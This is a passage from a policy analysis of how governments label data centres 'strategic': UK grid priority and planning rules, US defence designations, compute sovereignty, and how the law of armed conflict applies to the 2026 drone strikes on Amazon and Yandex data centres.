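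Some of the tests are easy for large companies to meet. By Epoch AI's multipliers, the big cloud companies' sites, at 1.2, would already meet the efficiency standard, but most others, at 1.4, would not. Walter Kulvik, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, told ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* that major developers already budget for local jobs and infrastructure, so the Covenant might make little difference to them.

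The government has not put a price on the Local Benefit Plan. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggest using what it expects from renewable energy as a guide: £5,000 per megawatt each year for onshore wind and £700 for solar. At those rates, Site B would pay £1.5 million or £210,000 a year, which is tiny compared with its construction cost of roughly $11 billion. The number of jobs may also disappoint residents. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus in Blyth, north-east England, which should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site.

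The security test would be awkward for Site B, because its developer uses the whole campus to train its own models. To offer the health service "secure access" to compute, the developer would have to reserve some chips or promise to free them up in an emergency. The Covenant does not set the number of chips.

### What a strategic site gains

The main benefit of the "strategic" label is access to electricity. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) cites an estimate by Ofgem, the energy regulator, that data centres account for about 73 GW of the queue for grid connections, across some 315 schemes. Britain's peak demand in 2025 was about 45 GW. Ofgem thinks many of the schemes are speculative. The government wants only about a twelfth of the queued data-centre capacity by 2030, and the label will help it choose which schemes to include.

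Under the Covenant, ministers plan to reserve future capacity for strategic sites and give them capacity freed when other projects leave the queue. They will also work with the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, to find places that could connect a site before 2030. If that is not enough, the government may transfer another data centre's pre-2030 connection contract to a strategic site.

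Those transfers could upset investors, because developers have paid for the contracts and lenders have relied on them. Legal 500 notes that a separate government document published the same day describes the transfers only as being under consideration. Neither document explains whether the original holder must agree or would be compensated.

"Exceptionally strategic" projects may also generate power on site while they wait for a grid connection, under a "tightly controlled framework" that the government has not yet written. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026), another law firm's analysis, questions the need for tight control, since developers already generate power this way and it relieves pressure on the grid. One possible reason is that temporary generators could become permanent while the developer kept grid capacity it wasn't using.

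### Who decides in Britain

A developer first needs a sponsor, which can be a government department, a devolved government or a regional mayor's authority. The government's Connections Accelerator Service then assesses the project against a Strategic Framework Document. A new Ministerial Control Centre will consider support for the selected projects. The minister for AI will chair it, with help from Treasury and energy ministers.

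The Strategic Framework Document is supposed to define "strategic", but the government had not published it by 19 November, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, and Legal 500 still listed the definition as unsettled two days later. The government intends to have the criteria in place for the next round of grid applications, due in mid-2027. It also has to decide who will check that developers meet the tests, when developers must submit evidence and what happens if they break their promises.

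According to Foot Anstey's *How the Demand Connections’ reform will impact data centre development*, an earlier official definition, in the government's March 2026 consultation, called a strategic demand project a "Government-identified demand Project eligible for the proposed Prioritisation mechanisms". This is circular, because the government identifies projects in order to give them priority, but it does make clear that the government chooses. Whiter, in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, a guide for the law firm Burges Salmon, stresses that central government, not the regulators, will choose the projects.

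The minister for AI therefore has to attract data centres to Britain and also judge which ones deserve scarce power, and these two jobs could conflict. The Treasury and energy ministers could act as a check if they are willing to turn down projects that a colleague supports.

### Critical defence facilities in the United States

American law has a narrower label, "critical defense facility". In Executive Order 14299, signed in May 2025 and mainly about advanced nuclear reactors for military bases and Energy Department sites, Trump told the energy secretary to start the process of giving AI data centres this label, where appropriate, if they are at the department's sites or operate in coordination with them. A data centre on private land could therefore qualify if it worked closely enough with, say, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

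The status comes from section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015 to prepare for attacks on the grid. A facility in the 48 contiguous states or the District of Columbia has to meet two conditions:

1. It is critical to the defence of the United States.
2. It is vulnerable to a disruption of the electricity that an outside supplier provides.

Once the secretary designates a facility, the electrical equipment that serves it becomes "defense critical electric infrastructure", unless the facility's owner or operator also owns or operates that equipment. The status matters most in a "grid security emergency", which the president must identify in writing. It can arise from a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm. The secretary may then order utilities to protect or restore the equipment, without notice or a hearing. Each order lasts up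 to 15 days and is renewable. The owner or operator of the designated facility pays the full extra cost of these measures.

The status does not speed up a grid connection or guarantee power during an ordinary shortage. It is also an odd fit for an order about reactors, because a data centre powered entirely by its own reactor would not depend on an outside supplier and so might fail the second condition.

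No AI data centre appears to have publicly received the status. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites to host AI data centres (Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River), but this does not confer the status. A data centre could have received it without a public announcement. When the department restricted purchases of Chinese equipment by utilities serving critical defence facilities in December 2020, it arranged to notify the companies directly instead of publishing a list of the facilities.

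The American status depends on one of the three reasons, that the armed forces or nuclear agencies rely on the site, while Britain's label could rest on any of them. For sites it merely wants built, the US government uses other measures, such as the faster permits under Executive Order 14318.

### When compute counts as a country's own

Healey said he wanted to build on "sovereignty and security". Governments often treat compute on their own soil as sovereign. Research and policy papers set different conditions for calling compute sovereign.

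Matt Clifford, a technology investor who wrote the British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, divided a country's compute into three parts. The public sector owns or allocates "sovereign" compute, private companies own "domestic" compute inside the country, and "international" compute comes through agreements with partners. Most of the 6 GW would be "domestic", because private companies would build it and decide who used it. The government's exercises on prioritising essential services might lead to some public control, but they do not give ministers a right to the chips.

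The Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu proposed a different scheme in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), based on where the machines are, which country's company runs them and which country's company supplies the chips. Many countries host AI chips, fewer have a large cloud company of their own, and hardly any have a maker of advanced AI chips. A stricter test could also cover who manufactures the chips and who makes the factory's machines, and no country would pass. Even American chip designers rely heavily on factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch lithography machines to print the circuits.

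What a country needs depends on what it is worried about.

| Danger | What would help |
|---|---|
| A foreign court orders the operator to hand over data | An operator outside that court's reach |
| Another government stops exports of chips | A stock of chips and spare parts, or a second supplier |
| War or damaged cables cut the country off | Machines at home |
| A world shortage makes compute scarce | A legal or contractual right to be served first |

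Suppose an American cloud company owns Site C, a data centre in England that the British defence ministry uses. If someone cut the undersea cables, the ministry could probably keep working. But an American court might be able to obtain its files, a risk that Europe's cloud grades mostly address. In a global compute shortage, the ministry's access to the site would depend on its contract.

Hosting is also the easiest of these conditions to measure, which may be why governments emphasise it. *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from the trade policy research centre CITP, counts 218 data centres in London, nearly two-thirds of the UK total. A country can therefore host plenty of compute and still depend heavily on one city's power supply.

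The Tony Blair Institute expects that by 2030 only a handful of countries will have the capital, compute and electricity needed to lead in AI. If so, Britain is unlikely to own every layer, and would do better to spend its money on protecting itself against selected dangers. The Covenant's aims of secure access to models and remaining "in the conversation" internationally are more realistic than full independence, but they are vaguer, and an official could use them to justify almost any large site.

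### Fixed rules or individual decisions

A government can define "strategic" with a rule that anyone can apply, or pick sites one by one. Developers tend to prefer rules because they want to know whether a site will qualify before they buy the land. In a related part of British planning law, ministers can treat a data centre as "nationally significant" and take the decision away from the local council. The law firm CMS complained that, without specific guidance, developers could not tell which projects would qualify. Uncertainty about the grid label is likely to be more expensive. Legal 500 expects strategic status to affect what a site is worth, so a buyer could overpay for land if its owner misjudged the minister's intentions.

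Companies lobby under both systems. When officials write a rule, companies can argue over the threshold, often in public because the government consults on it. When officials choose sites individually, each developer has a reason to lobby for its own project. The British process formally requires developers to win over a sponsor, and a mayor who wants construction jobs may readily agree to be one.

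Developers can manipulate rules. They can build just under a threshold to avoid duties, or cross one to gain a privilege by asking for more power than they need. The 73 GW queue suggests that asking for too much is already common.

Ofgem's proposals would make that expensive without anyone having to decide what is strategic. Developers would have to provide refundable security of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt for projects above 40 MW that affect the transmission network. For a project that needed 100 MW, about as much as Site C with its cooling, the security would be between £23.8 million and £71.3 million, and the developer would lose it by dropping out. Developers of data centres with a rated IT load of 10 MW or more would also have to show that they had a credible user. These rules would test whether a developer is serious, but a wealthy company with an unimportant project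 could easily pass.

Deciding case by case has a clear advantage where secrecy matters. A rule precise enough to identify every site that supports nuclear weapons research would help an attacker find them, so the US government has good reason to keep its list of critical defence facilities private. Secrecy is much harder to justify when a government is allocating a scarce commercial advantage. A developer who loses a connection contract to a rival should be able to find out why. The British government says it will publish details of the projects it considers strategic, which should make favouritism easier to spot.

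Individual decisions can also start sooner, since officials can choose an obvious candidate before they finish a definition. The Connections Accelerator Service was picking projects before the new framework existed. But the process slows down if every application needs a sponsor, an assessment and a ministerial meeting. A rule takes longer to write but then settles most cases at once, although someone still has to interpret it.

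The draft planning policy for data centres seems to combine the two approaches. *Reino Unido impulsa centros de datos estratégicos para IA con condiciones estrictas*, an article on the Spanish-language news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the draft uses a rated IT load of 100 MW as an indicative size for nationally significant sites. The figure is out for consultation, and reaching it would not qualify a site automatically. A size threshold makes sense for sites that the government wants built, because their size determines how much they add towards the 6 GW. It is a poor way to identify sites that services depend on, and officials would do better to judge those individually.

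### Planning and local opposition

Calling a site strategic may also be a way to override local residents. Since the government changed planning law, developers have been able to ask ministers to treat a data centre as a nationally significant infrastructure project. A minister then makes the final decision instead of the local planning authority (techUK, *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*, 2025). TechUK, a trade association for technology companies, had campaigned for the change and wanted developers to be able to choose between the two routes. A developer who expects opposition from a council can therefore avoid it, but residents who would prefer a national inquiry can't ask for one.

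The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) would strengthen this route in England. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it proposes a "presumption of consent", under which ministers would rarely refuse a site because of harm that remained after the developer had taken steps to reduce it. HeadTopics mentions exceptions for unacceptable risks to health or defence and for irreplaceable habitats. Councils could also take the statement into account when deciding ordinary applications. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and the draft may change.

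TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* reports over 1,600 objections to a 600 MW data centre at Auchertool in Fife, and more than 26,000 signatures against a 450 MW campus in north Wales. Foxglove (2026), a campaign group that brings legal cases against technology companies, asked the technology secretary to require a full environmental assessment for every proposed data centre, covering emissions from construction as well as from the site's electricity. The requirement would apply even to strategic sites, which is presumably part of its appeal to campaigners.

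The government's main reply is that strategic sites will have to do more for their neighbours than other sites do. Dan Tomlinson, the minister for growth, called data centres "essential infrastructure" and said that the UK had learned from the "free-for-all in parts of the US", according to Engadget. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised that the expansion would not simply serve "foreign firms and foreign billionaires". HM Treasury also points out in the Covenant that existing rules on water, noise, air quality and pollution still apply.

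This is a fair answer to residents who fear that a site will bring them nothing. It is a weaker answer to those who object to the site itself or think their council should decide, because a Local Benefit Plan pays for parks and buses but gives them no veto. Residents will also find it hard to challenge the claim that a site is strategic until the government defines the word.

The draft planning statement applies only to England, and in September 2026 the Scottish Parliament backed what TechRadar calls a de facto moratorium on very large data centres. The proposals for grid priority, however, cover the whole of Great Britain and do not need the consent of devolved governments, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026). A Whitehall department could therefore sponsor a site like Auchertool for an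 early connection while the Scottish authorities were still deciding whether to allow it to be built.

### The four sites

The table treats all four sites as British, and its last column covers whether the government would want such a site if nobody had built it yet.

| Site | Do services depend on it? | Does it give an advantage over rivals? | Does the government want it built? |
|---|---|---|---|
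| A: hospitals and banks, 3 MW | Yes | No | No sign of it; it would hold no AI chips |
| B: AI training, 300 MW | Hardly any | Yes | Yes; it would supply 5% of the 6 GW |
| C: consumers and a defence ministry, 80 MW | Yes | Some, through the ministry's work | Probably; it would supply about 1.3% |
| D: drug company's own cluster, 8 MW | No | Perhaps, in medicine | Not for its size |

Site A has the strongest claim based on dependence, but it would gain almost nothing from the Covenant because it already has its connection. It needs the protection that came with the 2024 critical infrastructure designation.

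Site B would be an attractive candidate for early power if its developer found a sponsor and offered some compute to public services. If the developer later switched the campus to serving the public, the government would have a second reason to call it strategic.

Only Site C has a claim to being strategic on all three counts, although much of its importance comes from the defence ministry. If the ministry left, officials would have to decide whether a chatbot used by millions of people is a service the country depends on. The American case for an AI sector is also weakest on this point.

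Whether Site D is strategic depends on what its biology models can do. The Covenant's tests don't cover that, and the site's 8 MW capacity doesn't indicate it. If a Swiss company owned the cluster, it would also be unclear which country had gained the advantage.

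## When a data centre becomes a lawful target in war

A government may call a data centre strategic, but an enemy who wants to bomb it has to apply a different test. That test comes from international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, which limits what each side may attack during a war. It applies equally to the country that started the war and the country defending itself.

Cloud companies had little reason to think about whether their data centres could be lawful targets until March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. By October, Russia and Ukraine were bombing each other's data centres.

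### The military-objective test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a "military objective" as an object that meets two conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it, wholly or partly, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

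Every other object is civilian, and deliberately attacking it is unlawful. There is no middle category for buildings that do a bit of both.

"Nature" covers things that are military in themselves, such as an army's command bunker. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) suggests that "location" could cover a data centre inside a secure military area. For most commercial sites, the important words are "use", which refers to the present, and "purpose", which means intended future use.

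The first condition is fairly easy to meet, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt. A data centre would meet it by storing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI, but not by holding personnel files for civilian park rangers, even if an army engineering corps employed them. The second condition is harder to meet because hitting that particular site must give the attacker a concrete benefit in the current conflict, not a speculative one.

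If an attacker doubts whether a normally civilian object is serving the enemy's forces, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to presume that it isn't. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual now contains a similar presumption. Neither text gives a percentage for how sure a commander has to be.

Even when a data centre is a military objective, the law limits attacks on it. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for this comparison, and no common unit for measuring lives and servers. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, such as disabling the military servers with a cyberattack if that would work as well as a bomb.

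Klonowska and Schmitt explain that an attacker need not consider mere inconvenience, so people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Losing critical medical services would count if the attacker could foresee it. Site A, the colocation building, would therefore get much more protection from serving hospitals than from serving banks.

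### Which countries the treaty binds, and the American reading

The protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* notes. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined it. But lawyers widely accept the protocol's definition of a military objective as customary law, which binds every state, and the American manual uses almost the same words.

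The United States interprets "military objective" more broadly than most countries do. It holds that an object can qualify by contributing to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which can include the income that pays for the fighting. American aircraft bombed the Islamic State group's oil lorries from 2015 on this reasoning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments consider such income too remote from military action to make its source a lawful target.

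Under the narrow reading, a data centre is a lawful target only if it helps the armed forces do something. Under the American reading, an enemy might argue that a large AI campus is a target because its earnings finance the war, even if no soldier uses it. The argument would be strongest against a country that depended on a few such sites for its income, as the Islamic State depended on oil. But the United States has about 45% of the world's data centres, according to Moffet and Travers, so it would be the most exposed if its enemies adopted the same reading.

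### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing at neighbouring states. On 1 March, according to Klonowska and Schmitt, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. *In the Line of Fire* (2026), by Hickey, Glick and other lawyers at Mayer Brown, gives the date as 2 March. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

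Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones", which are far enough apart for one to take over from another. Iran's strikes crippled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Several banks and the ride-hailing company Careem suffered outages. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September. Iran had attacked again in the meantime, and in July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

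Iranian state media gave two reasons for attacking the data centres. One was that the American military was using AI systems on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The other was that Iran wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a site's role before striking it and can't use the strike to find out.

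No public evidence shows that any army was using these buildings. Pentagon rules generally require the department to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so storage in the Gulf is unlikely. Running AI there is more plausible, because armed forces want fast responses close to the fighting. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and future military use was not almost certain, but that outsiders don't know enough to be sure. Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes.

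The public case for Iran relies heavily on Amazon's work for the Pentagon elsewhere, but the building itself has to serve the military. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* makes the same point about Ukrainian attacks on a Russian online retailer's warehouses, which had a common shareholder but not a common military function. On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 American companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets", according to Simanjuntak for the Asia Society. That warning also classified targets by owner, whereas the law requires evidence about each site.

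On 5 March American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports linking one to the Revolutionary Guard. A site that works for the Guard would be much easier to justify as a target than a commercial cloud, since the Guard is part of Iran's armed forces. Moffet and Travers think there is too little information to decide whether the strikes were lawful, but warn that they risked being indiscriminate.

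### Yandex and the Ukrainian data centres

On 8 October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a data centre owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. The strike caused a fire and shut down the site, which holds tens of thousands of servers. Yandex said it did not yet know whether the equipment could be repaired, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia's Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026).

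Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo. They run on Nvidia A100 chips and have trained YandexGPT, the company's language model. Yandex has not disclosed whether they survived. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and had slipped to about 101st by the time of the strike, but sanctions make it very hard to replace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Drones also disabled several modules at Yandex's Kaluga site on 9 October and hit its Vladimir site, which houses the third supercomputer, a day or two later.

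Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres since 23 September, damaging or destroying sites belonging to at least eight companies. Its defence ministry described four of them as "important strategic facilities of the armed forces of Ukraine", in the words of the Russian state media report *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (Sputnik, 2026). After a strike on a Kyiv data centre that it linked to the bank Ukrsibbank, the ministry said the Ukrainian military had used the site to process and store intelligence. If true, that would satisfy the first condition, but Fakti.bg's *Russia reports strike on Kiev data center and ship in Chelny Sea* found no independent confirmation.

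President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the Yandex strikes. He said that Ukraine always responded "in mirror-like fashion" to attacks on its data centres and that he could not share all the details, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia they could do the same. According to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian summary of the Politico article, the aim was to disrupt military planning and communications.

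Retaliation is a poor legal defence for striking a data centre. Article 52(1), reprinted in *Additional Protocols (1977) to the Geneva Conventions (1949) (Extracts)* (2022), prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so a Russian strike on a civilian data centre would not entitle Ukraine to hit one in return. The argument about disrupting military planning is better because it concerns what the sites do. If the Sasovo site was hosting military planning, Ukraine's wish for revenge would not make it a civilian object.

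Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Politico that the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centres probably broke humanitarian law. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in that law, said that storing secret military information or running military AI could make a data centre a lawful target. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports that hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not be enough. The Kremlin's remarks in CNA's *Kremlin says the government is discussing Yandex's problems after Ukrainian strikes* cover the company's difficulties and its users' losses but do not address the law.

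The Yandex data centre may not have been the drones' target. It shares its grounds with Sasta, a machine-tool maker whose customers include the Russian defence industry. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says it is unclear whether the intended target was the factory, the data centre or both. If Ukraine was aiming at the factory and the factory was a lawful target, the burnt servers would be incidental damage, and the question would be whether that damage was excessive.

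### One military tenant among hundreds

Suppose the defence ministry uses 5% of Site C, the 80 MW cloud site, to find targets in drone footage, and consumers use the rest. The ministry's 4 MW makes an effective contribution to military action, so Site C would probably be a military objective if hitting it would hamper the ministry. The prevailing legal view is that the whole building then qualifies, because a bomb can't hit only the ministry's servers.

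Lawyers disagree about how to treat the other 95%. On the view that Klonowska and Schmitt attribute to the United States and Israel, the attacker need not weigh damage to civilian servers inside the building, but must still consider the technicians, the neighbours and any hospital that would foreseeably lose its systems. The ICRC would also count the civilian servers that the attacker could identify and would require feasible steps to spare them. An attack might then be disproportionate if the ministry's work were marginal, but not if it were guiding an offensive.

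Both views let the enemy treat the building as a target, so the ministry puts the other customers at risk by renting space there. Separate racks can satisfy the Pentagon's cloud rules at Impact Level 5, but they would give those customers little protection from a drone strike. The law also requires the defending side to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians, and Moffet and Travers argue that governments should physically separate military data centres from civilian ones. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules. But Hickey and colleagues warn that full separation may not be feasible for many companies at present.

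The attacker also has to know that the ministry is there, and such contracts are often secret. The presumption of civilian use should protect Site C while the enemy only suspects the ministry's presence, but it will do little to deter an enemy that bombs on suspicion.

### Work that can move in minutes

Cloud software can shift work to another site when one fails. Klonowska and Schmitt think that hitting one of several copies still gives a definite military advantage, but a small one, which makes civilian harm easier to call excessive. So if the ministry's work would restart 200 km away within five minutes, a commander who knew this would have a weaker case for bombing Site C, which is full of civilian servers.

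This argument weakens with every site the enemy hits. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports an estimate that a source gave The Bell, a Russian news outlet. Yandex could lose one data centre without critical consequences, the source said, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could threaten its core services. A third strike could therefore bring a much larger military advantage than the first, but it would also harm civilians more, because they would have no backups left either. Some states, including Britain, have declared that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, which would let a commander judge the three strikes together.

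Spare capacity abroad cannot always replace a local data centre. Atlantic Council (2026) argues that Western cloud companies have enough computing power for Ukraine, but that Russia's efforts to cut connections may stop Ukraine from using it quickly. A modest local site could be worth more to an army than a huge one in another country. If military planning moves to another site, that site can also become a target.

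### A model that an army might use later

Site B, the 300 MW campus, trains AI models. An enemy army might one day use one of them to choose targets, but that possibility does not make the campus a lawful target. "Purpose" covers a future use that the enemy intends, such as hosting military AI under a signed contract, and Klonowska and Schmitt require near-certainty. Past training does not make the campus a lawful target either, because destroying the campus would not take the finished model away from the army.

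The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, whether New Carlisle, Amazon's huge site in Indiana, could be a lawful target. Anthropic built Claude partly on chips there, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. Kalpouzos said the answer depended on the facts at the moment of attack. He said the site could be a target if it were training the model at that time for use in military operations, for example by improving how it recognises objects.

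The table applies these views to the two sites, on the narrow reading of "military action".

| Site and its work at the time of attack | Military objective? |
|---|---|
| B: training a general model for sale to the public | No |
| B: trained a model last year that an army now uses | No, unless the site still supports it |
| B: fine-tuning a model for current military operations | Probably |
| B: under contract to run an army's targeting system from next month | Probably, by its purpose |
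| C: hosting only the ministry's recruitment website | Very unlikely |
| C: running the ministry's targeting software | Yes, if an attack would hamper it |

A developer could move Site B from the first row to the third in an afternoon. An enemy would find that change even harder to detect than a regulator would, and its mistakes would have worse consequences.

### Sabotage before any war

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make a separate claim about peacetime. They expect rivals who fear for their own survival to sabotage a state that seems close to dominating the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference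 with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb data centres.

This is a strategic argument, and the military-objective test can't make acting on it lawful. The test governs how states fight once an armed conflict exists. Whether they may use force at all depends on the UN Charter, which generally forbids it except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a model months from completion would be hard to present as an imminent one. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Covert sabotage that falls short of force may still violate the other country's sovereignty.

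Critics also doubt that MAIM would work. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND question the comparison with mutual assured destruction, which discourages states from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM has to stop them from developing a technology. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals can't reliably see how close a developer is to superintelligence. Rivals who count chips and data centres could miss an advance in methods, and a false alarm could provoke a needless attack.

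Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect knowledge, since a government that fears sabotage may slow down even if its rivals sometimes misjudge. That is plausible for a government that couldn't retaliate, but less so for one with nuclear weapons. The attacks of 2026 show that fairly cheap drones can disable large data centres, but they happened during open wars, so they are weak evidence of what states would risk in peacetime.

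### Does a label at home change anything?

A domestic label does not change a site's legal status in war. Britain designated all its data centres, some 450 buildings, as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but this neither made them military objectives nor gave them extra immunity. The Russian ministry's phrase "important strategic facilities" also has no legal force unless Russia can show what each site was doing for Ukraine's forces.

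The label a government gives a site can still be evidence of whether an attack on it was lawful. If a government calls a site critical because hospitals depend on it, an attacker will find it harder to claim that the harm to patients was unforeseeable. The American "critical defense facility" status could instead help the attacker, because the energy secretary must find that the site is critical to the country's defence. A public list of such sites would help an enemy argue that it had no reasonable doubt they were military targets, although the enemy would still have to show a definite military advantage from each attack.

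The word "strategic" is more ambiguous. In Britain, a site might be called strategic because it adds to the 6 GW target or because it holds data for the armed forces, and an enemy would have good reason to assume the second. Ministers could reduce that risk by publishing the grounds for a decision when they are civilian. New powers to protect sites could create similar ambiguity. A Russian decree of August 2026 lets the state take over poorly defended infrastructure, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, but state control alone would not make a data centre military.

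The ICRC is developing a digital version of the red cross to mark the computer systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organisations in wartime. Hickey and colleagues report that a prototype appeared in July 2026. The label signals protection that the law already gives, and it is meant to be read by hackers' software, so a drone operator would not see it. Hickey and colleagues also advise companies to publicise that their sites are civilian. Site B's developer could truthfully do so while it trained models for the public, but Site C's owner could not while the ministry's targeting software was running there.

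## What a label does: protection and access

A government's label can change a good deal about how a data centre runs in peacetime, though it can't shield the site from a drone. Some labels bring protection by requiring the operator to secure the site and officials to help. Others restrict access by limiting who may buy the chips, rent time on them or own the company. Different agencies usually run these controls, and each uses the criterion that suits its job.

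### Reporting an attack

The most common protective duty is to report serious cyberattacks to the authorities quickly. The deadlines are similar across countries, but the criteria for which data centres must meet them differ.

| Rule | Data centres covered | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| British bill, as introduced | Rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW for in-house sites | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 |
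| Australian Act | Mainly used for business critical data of governments or essential services | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Medium-sized and large companies in listed industries | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month |
| US reporting act of 2022 | Companies in a critical infrastructure sector; the draft rule spares most small ones | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom |

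The British duty is not yet in force. The American duty applies only once CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA had postponed that rule to 2026.

Under the British bill, a data centre operator must also warn customers whom the incident is likely to harm. For Site A, the colocation building, this warning could matter more than the report to Ofcom, because a hospital that hears of the incident early can switch to paper before its records become unreliable. The maximum fine for serious breaches is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

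These duties work less well for theft. Suppose hackers spend a month copying a model from Site B, the 300 MW training campus, while the site runs normally. The bill covers events that harm either a system's security or its operation, but their seriousness depends on factors such as disruption, duration and the number of users affected. The developer is the site's only user and has lost no service, so it could plausibly argue that it doesn't have to report the theft.

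### Warnings and police

In October 2026 attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until shops had to throw away stock. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's client alert, recounts the attack because data centres also depend on control systems that outsiders could reach. An operator that learned how the attackers got in could check its own cooling system for the same weakness.

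Sector labels are supposed to provide such warnings. In Britain, the 2024 designation gave every data centre a route to the National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, companies get warnings through their sectors, and participation is mostly voluntary. But much of the best information is secret, and few people at a data centre company may be allowed to read it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an August 2025 essay by the RAND researcher Nevo, proposed that American intelligence agencies collect information specifically on threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances for key industry staff.

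Labels have much less effect on who responds to an alarm. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article from October 2026, points out that the responding officer comes from nearby, perhaps from a force with only a handful of officers, even though the data centre's customers may be thousands of miles away. A company's own plan may not settle how firefighters get through a locked gate, or who decides when restoring service would destroy evidence. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has a great many data centres, wants operators and emergency services to rehearse together, including checking whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m.

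The article recommends that operators contribute training and equipment, which seems fair, since a rural county did not choose the job of guarding a frontier AI model. It also warns police against treating lawful opposition to a data centre as a security threat. This is more likely when a minister has called the site strategic and thousands of residents have signed a petition against it.

Britain has one label that directly changes police powers. Under the National Security Act 2023, ministers can declare a site a "prohibited place" if this is reasonably necessary to protect the country's safety or interests. Police can then order people to leave the site and the area around it. Ministers make these declarations in published regulations, so declaring a site also makes its importance public.

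### RAND's five security levels

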